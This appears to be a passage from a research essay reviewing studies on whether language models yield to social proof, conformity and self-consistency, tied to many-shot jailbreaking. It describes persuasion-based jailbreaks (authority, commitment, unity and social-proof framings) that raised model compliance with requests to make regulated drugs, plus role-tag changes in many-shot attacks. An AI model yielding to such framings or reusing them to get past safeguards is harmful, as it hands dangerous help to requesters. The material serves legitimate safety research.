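A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of compliant answers but no statement of how common such answers are. Telling a model what others do is therefore a more direct test of whether it responds to anything like social proof. It is also much closer to a classic norm message, such as a towel card that reports what most guests do without showing anyone doing it. Researchers have added such statements to requests that models often refuse. They have also copied Asch's experiment by giving models other participants' wrong answers.

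### Persuading models to comply

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Cialdini's principles of persuasion on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Cialdini was on the team, and his list now has a seventh principle, unity, or shared identity. In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

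Another language model graded each response as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The compliance rates include partial answers, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an article based partly on an interview with Meincke and Shapiro. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

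| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so these rates don't show how often the models answer harmful requests in general. The team also warns against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they turned each principle into a prompt.

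Social proof multiplied the odds of compliance by about 2.4, compared with Carlsson and colleagues' average of about 1.25 for hotel towel cards. However, the team's example of a social-proof prompt isn't a clean test of a norm message. Its control already describes the topic as common in university courses, so the control rate of 57% may include some effect of social proof. The persuasive version adds that students commonly explore the topic in different ways. This describes what students do, not what AI assistants do, and it might work by making the request look like ordinary coursework rather than by showing how others respond to it.

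Commitment, in which the model answered an easier, related request before receiving the objectionable one, had the largest effect. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, because a person who grants a small favour is more likely to grant a larger one later. It gives the model an actual example of compliance, while the social-proof message only reports compliance, so it is closer to a many-shot prompt. But the control in the team's example had no earlier exchange, so some of the increase could come from having related material in the conversation rather than from the model staying consistent with its own answer.

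Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, had earlier tested the same principles on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model without a reasoning step. In 28,000 conversations, they asked it either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug, and persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The social-proof prompt for the insult used a descriptive norm about language models, stating that 92% of those in a study had complied with such requests. The control prompt gave the figure as 8%. The model insulted the user 95.8% of the time after the high figure and 90.4% after the low one. For the drug request, social proof raised compliance from 1.0% to 17.5%.

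The 90.4% compliance rate is hard to explain as social proof, because if only 8% of other models complied, a model that followed the majority should have refused. The rest of the wording probably mattered more, since it mentioned a study and assured the model that the user didn't mind. For the same insult, compliance in the seven control conditions ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%, although none of them was meant to persuade. The norm had a real effect, but it was small compared with the effect of these accidental differences in wording.

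The later study found a much smaller overall effect, 16 percentage points compared with 39 in the earlier one. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' reasoning and to dropping the easier insult request. During testing, the reasoning models sometimes described a persuasion attempt in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when this happened, and compared it to people rebelling against a sales tactic they have spotted.

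### Asch's experiment with models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, gave four small open models questions that they could answer correctly alone. The prompt then listed the answers of up to nine other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. Every model conformed to some extent, and more often when it was less confident in its original answer. When the other participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, Llama 3 8B lost little accuracy, so the effect depended on the participants' agreement and not just their presence.

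The same study also replaced the list of answers with one sentence stating that all earlier participants had chosen a certain option. This substantially reduced conformity, even though both versions contained the same information about the majority. Llama 3 8B's attention had concentrated on the repeated answer in the list, so part of what looked like deference to a group may have been a response to repetition. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues more generally that most conformity in such tests doesn't depend on a speaker.

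Repetition can't explain all of the conformity, though, because models conformed more when the participants spoke in varied, natural sentences instead of repeating a bare answer. Confident wording raised conformity further. Hesitant wording lowered it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, as one would expect if models give less weight to doubtful sources, but raised it in Mistral and Qwen 2.

Models from 2026 still conform, but only towards some answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. The repetition showed how close a model was to giving the other answer anyway, whereas asking many questions once each would have shown only how often it changed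 its answer. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna's most common word was "relentless".

The researchers then offered the model a choice between its most common word and an alternative, along with two filler words that fitted the blank but gave the sentence a largely different meaning. The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten other participants. These participants all gave whichever of the two main words the model had chosen less often alone. With ten participants, the share of choices that went to the majority's word rose as follows:

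| Alternative to the model's most common word | Average rise |
|---|---|
| A word the model had often written itself | 49 points |
| A word it had never written, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it had never written, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it had never written, far in meaning | 0 points |

The rise for words the model had often written itself ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model moved by more than two points for words far in meaning. Asch's participants, by contrast, accepted plainly wrong lines on more than a third of critical trials. The comparison is loose because a word that fits the blank but changes the sentence's meaning isn't wrong in the way a mismatched line is.

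Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken the first row to informational influence, because the group may be settling the model's uncertainty between plausible answers. They think a move towards a word the model never wrote is closer to normative influence, though they don't claim that models feel social pressure. But a word can be plausible to a model and still not appear in 100 attempts. A word the model writes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing. The 30-point and 24-point rises may therefore reflect informational influence too.

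One would expect this whole pattern if the majority simply multiplied the odds of its answer. Suppose ten participants multiply the odds by ten. An answer with a probability of 20% would rise to 71%, but one with a probability of 0.01% would rise to only 0.1%, and 100 trials would almost certainly miss the change. A harmful answer from a safety-trained model may start out equally unlikely. A reported majority could then raise its probability without producing a single harmful response, much as the first few examples do in a many-shot prompt.

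### Whose answers carry weight

If models treat others' answers as evidence, they should give more weight to people who are likely to know the answer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested this on Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, using 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, which covered reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt stated that up to nine friends of the user, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was wrong half the time. It gave only the size of the group and its shared answer, without showing individual responses.

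When nine experts were wrong about a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the nine were language models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models. These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always matches a wrong majority. The models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong when they answered alone, so nine other language models raised the error rate on these questions by only about five percentage points, and nine experts by about 25.

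In a second experiment, the models were given conflicting answers from one person and another language model. They seldom changed their original answers. When they did on reading questions, they moved towards the person's answer 91% of the time if the person was an expert, but only 40% of the time if the person was a friend, and otherwise moved towards the other model's answer.

The preference for human experts may depend on the task. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the same models had to bet on whose predictions would be right, they chose an accurate algorithm more readily than an equally accurate person, so a model's trust ratings are a poor guide to its choices.

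A model's own assigned status also affects how much it follows a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), researchers told models that the members of a wrong majority either held or lacked a safety credential, and gave some of the models the same credential. A majority with the credential strongly influenced models whether or not they had it themselves, but a majority without it had more influence on models that also lacked it than on models that had it. Cialdini's principle that people follow similar others would predict that difference, but so would an evidence account, because a model with no credential has less reason to trust its own judgment over the group's.

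### Groups with a history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested whether a group's past answers affect how much a model follows it. The study placed one model among six agents with scripted answers and used 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions. When all six agents gave a wrong answer, the largest models from five families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, switched to a wrong answer on an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The average rose to 31.3% if the agents had been right in earlier rounds. Nobody told the models which earlier answers were correct, so they seem to have judged the agents' reliability for themselves.

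The models did worst, losing 47.2% of their correct answers, when the agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but the models were departing from the current majority. They may have learned to treat the group as unreliable, but a careful observer would then ignore the group and keep the answer it could work out alone. Or several rounds of wrong answers may have led the models to continue giving wrong answers, which would be closer to many-shot jailbreaking than to Asch's experiment.

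Larger models were generally more independent. Across the rounds designed to create trust or doubt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 kept 19.6% of its originally correct answers, while the 72-billion-parameter version kept 57.6%. In Anthropic's experiments with many-shot insults, however, larger models were more susceptible. This difference is evidence against treating conformity to a group and many-shot jailbreaking as a single weakness, although larger models may also resist the group because the questions are easier for them.

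Weng and colleagues asked two of the models to explain answers they had changed in the group. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged conformity in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen 2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260. Asch's participants also underestimated how often they had yielded.

### Named ballots and performance reviews

Most of these experiments can't separate informational from normative influence, because the questions have right answers. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on which of two fruits to display in a room. The model had a stated preference for one fruit, and the colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other.

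Bito and colleagues define normative conformity as the additional conformity that appears when a vote has social consequences. They measured it by changing one sentence of the prompt at a time. That sentence specified whether the ballot was secret or named, whether the vote counted towards a performance review, or whether the colleagues were permanent teammates or strangers the model wouldn't work with again. For comparison, another version stated that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, which gave the model an informational reason to follow them.

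Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted towards a review, as did four other models. Four models conformed more with permanent teammates than with strangers, and five conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the changes. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time with a named ballot, so it could not conform more.

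A named ballot gives no one more information about fruit, so weighing evidence doesn't easily explain these results. But they come from one trivial question. Bito and colleagues also ran most of the models on settings that produce nearly the same answer each time, so the 120 repetitions in each condition provide far less information than 120 separate human votes would.

Bito and colleagues also compared how the activations of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the ballot became named and when the colleagues became better informed. The two changes pushed the activations in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, and in much more similar directions in the last five. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have separate mechanisms. But the two prompts contained different sentences, one about ballots and one about a room, which would affect the early layers differently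 even if neither sentence influenced the vote.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes what Bito and colleagues found as an "emulated stake". A model has no reputation to lose, but it learned from text by people who did, and may act as though it had one too. Anagnou and Salge note that the other participants in a typical conformity test are lines of text that can't reward or punish the model. In their view, the model reproduces a pattern of human behavior without the social life that maintains it among people.

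### Human habits or evidence?

Meincke and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They call models "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives despite having no human experience. In human writing, people often agree to something after being told it is popular, so a model trained to predict text would learn to produce agreement after claims of popularity. In later training, human raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which could strengthen the tendency. Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible explanation but don't claim to have established it.

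Bajaj and Tiganj point out that a model faces no embarrassment for disagreeing. They suggest that it has learned to treat expert opinion as strong evidence, but allow that it may have learned to follow any cue to defer.

The parahuman and evidence accounts can both be true, because the first is about where the tendency comes from and the second is about what the model does with the information. For example, a model could have learned from human writing that majorities are usually right. The accounts lead to different predictions only when a social cue has influence without carrying information.

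A high rate of conformity therefore doesn't favour either account. Suppose that experts are right 80% of the time and judge independently. Each expert who disagrees with a model multiplies the odds against its answer by four, so nine multiply them by about 262,000. Even an ideal observer who was 99% sure of its own answer should then switch to theirs. The experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment were right only half the time, but the models had no information that would reveal this, so following the experts may have been a sensible inference from a false report.

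The evidence account fits the greater influence of experts and of plausible answers well. It has a harder time explaining the named ballots and the effect of unity. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one drug request 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% when it came from the model's supposed sister. Being someone's sister doesn't make a request safer, though a model might take it as a sign that the person can be trusted.

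*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers more easily turn a model's right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Weighing evidence doesn't readily explain this pattern either, because if models are usually more confident when they are right, their correct answers should be harder to change than their wrong ones.

The role of human feedback in the parahuman account is less certain. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow instructions. This suggests that the tendency came from the original training text and that later training weakened it. But their tests don't isolate the effect of human ratings, and a model without instruction tuning may also be more likely to repeat whatever is in its prompt.

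Meincke and Shapiro made a more telling observation in their interview with Dolan. A survey in which people recommended that a model do something made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. If the model were working out how an AI should behave, the survey of AIs should have been at least as informative. The observation favours the parahuman account, because human writing mostly describes people responding to other people. But the interview gives no figures for it, and GPT-4o mini did respond to the report about other language models.

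A better test would make the other votes uninformative but keep the social consequences of disagreeing. Researchers could tell a model that the other voters had chosen by tossing a coin, then make its ballot either secret or named. If the model responds only to evidence, it should ignore the votes in both cases. If it conforms only when the ballot is named, it is responding to something other than evidence. It might still be inferring that the prompt's writer wants it to conform, so researchers should also vary whether the prompt gives a reason for mentioning the ballot.

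Anagnou and Salge propose comparing models before and after each stage of training, which would help show whether the tendency comes from human text or from feedback. They also propose placing models in groups whose members can reward or punish one another, and measuring what the models do as well as what they say.

If models had absorbed human responses to social cues in general, they should also respond to persuasion techniques that provide no evidence, such as the door-in-the-face technique. In this technique, a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then retreats to a smaller one. People comply with the smaller request more often than if they had heard it alone, perhaps because they feel they should return the concession. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the technique worked again in a recent replication with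 people, but that strategies based on retreating have been among the weakest in long attempts to persuade models.

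## Do the examples show other agents' behaviour or the model's own?

Social proof concerns other people's behaviour, but the compliant answers in a standard many-shot prompt carry the same label as the answer the model is about to give. If the model treats them as its own earlier answers, the closest human parallel is staying consistent with one's own past behaviour rather than following a crowd.

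This objection is weakest in assuming that the model interprets the answers as its own because they are labelled as the assistant's. The model never wrote them, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a gap between the role tags in a prompt and a model's internal representation of who is speaking. The parallel also depends on how people respond to their own conduct, including conduct that someone has falsely attributed to them.

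### How people learn from their own behaviour

In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem set out self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. A man unsure whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it. Bem argued that when feelings are weak or unclear, a person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer."

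If Bem is right, consistency and social proof are closer than the objection assumes, because in both a person infers something from conduct. They differ in what the person concludes. A hotel guest who learns that other guests reuse their towels may decide that reusing them is sensible. If he notices that he reuses his own, he may decide that he is the sort of person who does.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, similar changes happen because people feel discomfort when they act against their beliefs, so they change either the belief or the behaviour. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* suggests that self-perception theory better fits people whose views are vague, while dissonance theory better fits people whose actions clearly contradict their beliefs. Neither theory applies easily to a safety-trained model, which usually has a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests and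 probably feels no discomfort.

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the foot-in-the-door effect by telephoning women in Palo Alto, California, with a few questions about soap. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing the household products. Of those who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who were asked only for the visit.

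In a second experiment, the researchers asked householders to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. With no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small road-safety sign. Nearly half agreed after signing a petition about a different cause, even though someone else made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that these householders had begun to see themselves as people who agree to such requests.

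Later studies found much weaker effects. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half the studies found no effect or a reverse effect. Jerry Burger concluded in 1999 that self-perception is only one of several processes involved, some of which make people less likely to comply.

In Freedman and Fraser's study, compliance spread from one cause to another. Many-shot jailbreaking can similarly work on a topic missing from the examples if the examples are varied enough. But Freedman and Fraser's participants had actually granted the first request, as had the models in Meincke and colleagues' commitment test, whereas a many-shot prompt attributes answers to the model that it never gave.

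### Defending choices one never made

Psychologists have also given people false histories of their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, a failure that researchers call choice blindness. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

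Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey that secretly reversed two of their answers, and then discussed what they had apparently said. Most (69%) missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. To explain such results, *Depolarizing American voters* proposes, much as Bem would, that people interpret their own survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind them.

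False histories don't always work. People notice between a third and a half of swaps that involve moral or political attitudes (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions did not shift, although those of Swedish participants in earlier research had.

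Wu also tested choice blindness in 15 language models. Each model chose the better of two replies and explained why, and Wu then told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the models first gave their choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the 15 models showed a significant increase, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

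Wu's models could check the claim against the real answer they had given earlier in the conversation. A model reading a many-shot prompt has no such answer, because the invented dialogues are its only history. A person could check a forged record of their own words against memory, but the model can only compare the answers with what it would have written.

### Changing the role tags

If many-shot jailbreaking depends on the model's consistency with its own turns, putting the bad behaviour under another label should weaken the attack. Anthropic tried three label changes on the insult test. The first swapped the tags, so that the "assistant" asked the questions and the "user" gave the insulting answers. The second translated the tags into another language, and the third replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

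All three changes altered the height of the power-law curve but left its slope about the same, so adding examples strengthened the attack at about the same rate as before. The changes seemed to make the attack more effective overall, contrary to the consistency account. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the new formats were unlike the conversations used in safety training.

Perhaps the label doesn't matter to this learning, or the model may come to treat whichever speaker gives the answers as the assistant. A separate Anthropic experiment provides some evidence for the second possibility. Researchers measured the average difference between a model's activations at the assistant tag and at the user tag. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the user and assistant tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "orange"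 became more like those at a real assistant tag, and those at "banana" became more like those at a user tag.

These were ordinary conversations, so the same may not happen during a jailbreak. The measured difference may also represent the role of answering questions rather than any concept the model has of itself. Someone reading a play in which Orange always answers Banana's questions will learn which character answers without believing that he is Orange.

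The tag experiments also don't test whether the model follows other speakers. In every version, the final answer had the same label as the earlier answers, so the model was always continuing the speaker who had already misbehaved. A test would need to put the examples under one name and ask for the final answer under another.

*Slot Machines* (2026) suggests why the current speaker might matter more than a fixed identity. It describes separate "slots" in a model's activations that hold information about people or things in a conversation. One slot held things the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. A model might therefore keep each speaker consistent with that speaker's past. If so, the examples would have a similar effect under any label, and "the model's own conduct" would mean the conduct of whichever speaker it is currently writing.

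But models don't represent all characters alike. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered as the usual assistant, played an assigned role, and wrote a character in a story. The role-played personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, while the story characters lacked it. The compliant speaker in a many-shot prompt could be closer to either, because the script is fiction but its format presents the speaker as the assistant.

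### Whether models recognise their own words

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of the label directly by giving 25 open models the same short texts as assistant, user or system messages. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version differed from those for both other versions. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index. When asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant version, while none of the other 12 did.

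Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77% for messages under its own label and at most 7% for those under other labels. The researchers had written all the texts, so the model was attributing to itself words it had never produced. The probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10% when the researchers left out an empty reasoning section that normally comes with the assistant's messages.

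The self-index also affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said they would choose the secret number, and the model had to work out whether it or the user had written that message. When Li and colleagues edited the activations that carry the self-index, several models switched roles as predicted. Some models could therefore be influenced by the examples in a many-shot prompt because they treat them as their own past behaviour. But the 12 models without a self-index would need another way to identify their own past behaviour, and the texts in the study were neutral descriptions rather than answers a model would normally refuse to give.

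Models can also distinguish their own writing from another model's when both carry the assistant label. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own reply. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is close to zero when one token is nearly certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was almost zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

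This recognition may only be familiarity. A model assigns high probability to its own wording, and G. and Lindsey found that high-probability text makes its next predictions more confident. But Anthropic used another model to write the invented dialogues, so a large model may process them as unfamiliar text despite the label. That would fit social proof better than consistency, although unfamiliar text doesn't necessarily seem to come from another agent.

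Models can also sometimes say that a word in their answer was unintentional. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. They then repeated the test, but added a representation of the random word to the model's activations before the replaced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding the representation after the answer didn't have this effect.

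The model therefore seems to identify words as its own partly by comparing them with what it was about to generate. G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B, which could often report that someone else had written the start of its answer. These reports nearly disappeared when the researchers altered the model's stored information about the question to match the inserted text.

If the same comparison operates in a many-shot prompt, its result should change as the examples accumulate. The first compliant answer conflicts with the refusal the model was about to give, so the model should treat it as someone else's. After a hundred examples, the model may predict a compliant answer. A planted answer would then match that prediction, and the model might treat it as its own. Researchers could check this by asking models, after different numbers of examples, whether they had meant to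 give the latest answer.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of whether it matters whose behaviour a model is shown, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and let it answer again. They showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

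| Stated source of the first answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma much more likely to keep it, but seeing the same kind of answer credited to another model made no significant difference. This is hard to explain as weighing evidence, because a model could work out its own earlier answer again, whereas another model's answer might add information. The preference for consistency therefore seems specific to the model's own behaviour. Gemma didn't ignore other models in general, since it often followed the adviser, whose accuracy was given in the prompt.

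The effect was much weaker when the earlier answer was obviously wrong. In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own original answer only 8.8% of the time. A single compliant answer to a harmful request may be equally easy to reject, but hundreds of them might be harder to reject.

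In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested for consistency in opinions by having GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asking for its true view of him. Its ratings of Putin moved towards the position it had argued. In a second study with 900 conversations, they told the model which essay to write in some prompts, and in others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

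When GPT-4o was told to write the essay, writing a favourable one raised its ratings by 0.95 of a standard deviation compared with writing on an unrelated subject, and writing a hostile one lowered them by 0.81. When it was given an apparent choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09, about a third larger. People also change their attitudes more when they think they acted freely. But their attitudes usually change little when someone orders the essay, whereas GPT-4o showed most of the shift even without a choice.

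Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study with an essay that either the model or the user had supplied. The ratings moved towards the essay in both cases, so the model didn't need to have written it. Their experiments didn't vary how much choice the model appeared to have, but they argue that models often respond to small changes in wording for reasons unrelated to a sense of self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that new data invalidate the criticism. They also say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

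Authorship mattered in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment but wasn't necessary for an effect in Cummins and colleagues'. This may be because the models read different kinds of text. With a bare "a" or "b", a model has little information except who chose it, while an essay contains arguments and a tone that can influence later text whoever wrote them. Many-shot examples are full answers and so are more like essays. I therefore expect much of their effect to remain when the author changes, though it may be somewhat stronger when the model takes the answers to be its own.

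### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would give a model identical examples and change only whether they are attributed to the model itself, another model, or people. In every condition, the model would give its final answer under its own label. Mild rudeness would be a suitable behaviour to test because safety training discourages it but it does little harm.

The examples' position in the prompt needs separate control. Answers from people would normally appear as quotations in the user's message, and answers from the model as assistant turns, so a simple comparison would change the format along with the author. Researchers could keep the answers in the assistant's turns and add a sentence crediting them to someone else, then put the same answers in quotations and credit them to the model. The accounts predict different results:

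| What the model is doing | Effect of crediting the answers to others | Effect of moving the answers into quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Staying consistent with its own conduct | Much less rudeness | Little change if the prompt still credits the model |
| Treating others' conduct as evidence | Rudeness persists, especially if the others are numerous or similar to the model | Little change |
| Continuing a pattern | Little change | Less rudeness, whoever the stated author is |

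Researchers would also have to ask the model who wrote the answers, because a sentence about authorship can't test anything if the model ignores it. They should use several prompt lengths to see whether the stated author changes only the model's starting tendency, as the role tags did, or changes how much each further example counts.

The examples could be real answers that the same model gave in other conversations, which it can't remember. This condition has no clear human equivalent. The answers would be the model's own behaviour if we identify the model with its weights, but another agent's if we identify it with the current conversation.

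With Li and colleagues' method, researchers could run the test without changing the prompt. In a model that has a self-index, they could remove it from the invented answers and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. If the model then became less likely to copy the behaviour, that would show it had been treating the answers partly as its own. If nothing changed, that would show the attack doesn't depend on the self-index, and consistency with the model's own past would be a less likely explanation.

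## Do people and models discount repeated or irrelevant examples?

The answers in a many-shot prompt all have the same origin, whether or not a model takes them for its own. In Anthropic's experiments, one model wrote every dialogue. An observer who knew this wouldn't count the dialogues as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. If ten people report that a bridge is closed but nine of them heard it from the tenth, their reports are worth about as much as one person's, because if the tenth is mistaken, they all are.

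Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, calculate how much agreement is worth in such cases. In their example, five sixths of the balls in a red urn are red and the rest are blue, while a blue urn has the opposite proportions. An experimenter secretly empties one urn into a bag and shows balls from it to three friends, who all conclude that it was the red urn. The observer then sees a blue ball. Each ball multiplies the odds in favour of the urn of its own colour by five, so the right conclusion depends on how many balls lie behind the friends' answers:

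| What the friends saw and heard | Balls their answers reveal | Odds on the red urn | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different ball each, in separate rooms | 3 | 5 × 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 25 to 1 | 96% |
| A different ball each, after hearing the earlier answers | 2 | 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The same ball | 1 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 to 1 | 50% |

These figures hold if each friend names the likelier urn, or the one matching her own ball when the odds are even. In the middle case, the third friend has already heard two people name the red urn, so she would name it even if her own ball were blue, and her answer adds no evidence about which urn it is.

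### Information cascades

The third friend's choice no longer depends on their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this situation an informational cascade.

Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and sees where earlier diners went but not what tips they had. The first diner follows his tip. The second goes to the same restaurant if her tip agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because one tip on each side leaves the odds even. If both have chosen A, the third diner should choose A even when his tip favours B, because the two earlier choices favour A by about 3 to 1 and his tip favours B by only 7 to 3. The fourth diner knows that the third would have chosen A whatever his tip, so she learns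 nothing from his choice. She faces the same decision he did and also chooses A, as does everyone after her.

When a hundred people have gone to A, the odds that it is the better restaurant are still only about 3 to 1. If ten people had gone there based only on their own tips, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. With tips of this accuracy, about a quarter of cascades end with everyone in the worse restaurant, even though each diner makes the best choice they can and none wants to conform for its own sake. Because a cascade rests on so little information, a small piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain sudden changes in fashion this way.

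In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory by showing each participant a private draw from an urn. Participants announced their guesses in turn and earned money for guessing correctly. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. But in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran their own experiment to test whether participants were weighing the evidence, and found little sign that they were. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better.

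Longer experiments also depart from the theory, in which an undisturbed cascade lasts forever. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues saw cascades collapse soon after they formed and then form again. When a new cascade settled on the opposite answer, the change was more often than not from wrong to right. Some participants evidently still acted on their own information when the theory predicted they would ignore it, so people in these experiments were less willing to follow a crowd than an ideal observer would be.

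### When people miss a shared source

Whalen and colleagues tested their three cases on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 123 participants read about the friends, saw a ball of the opposite colour and judged which urn had filled the bag. Participants gave less weight to friends who had all seen the same ball. They didn't clearly give less weight to friends who had heard one another's answers, and a second experiment had the same result. In a third, the researchers changed the task so that the ideal answers differed more, and participants then gave less weight to both groups of friends. Richardson et al. (2025) describe the evidence on whether people guard against cascades as mixed.

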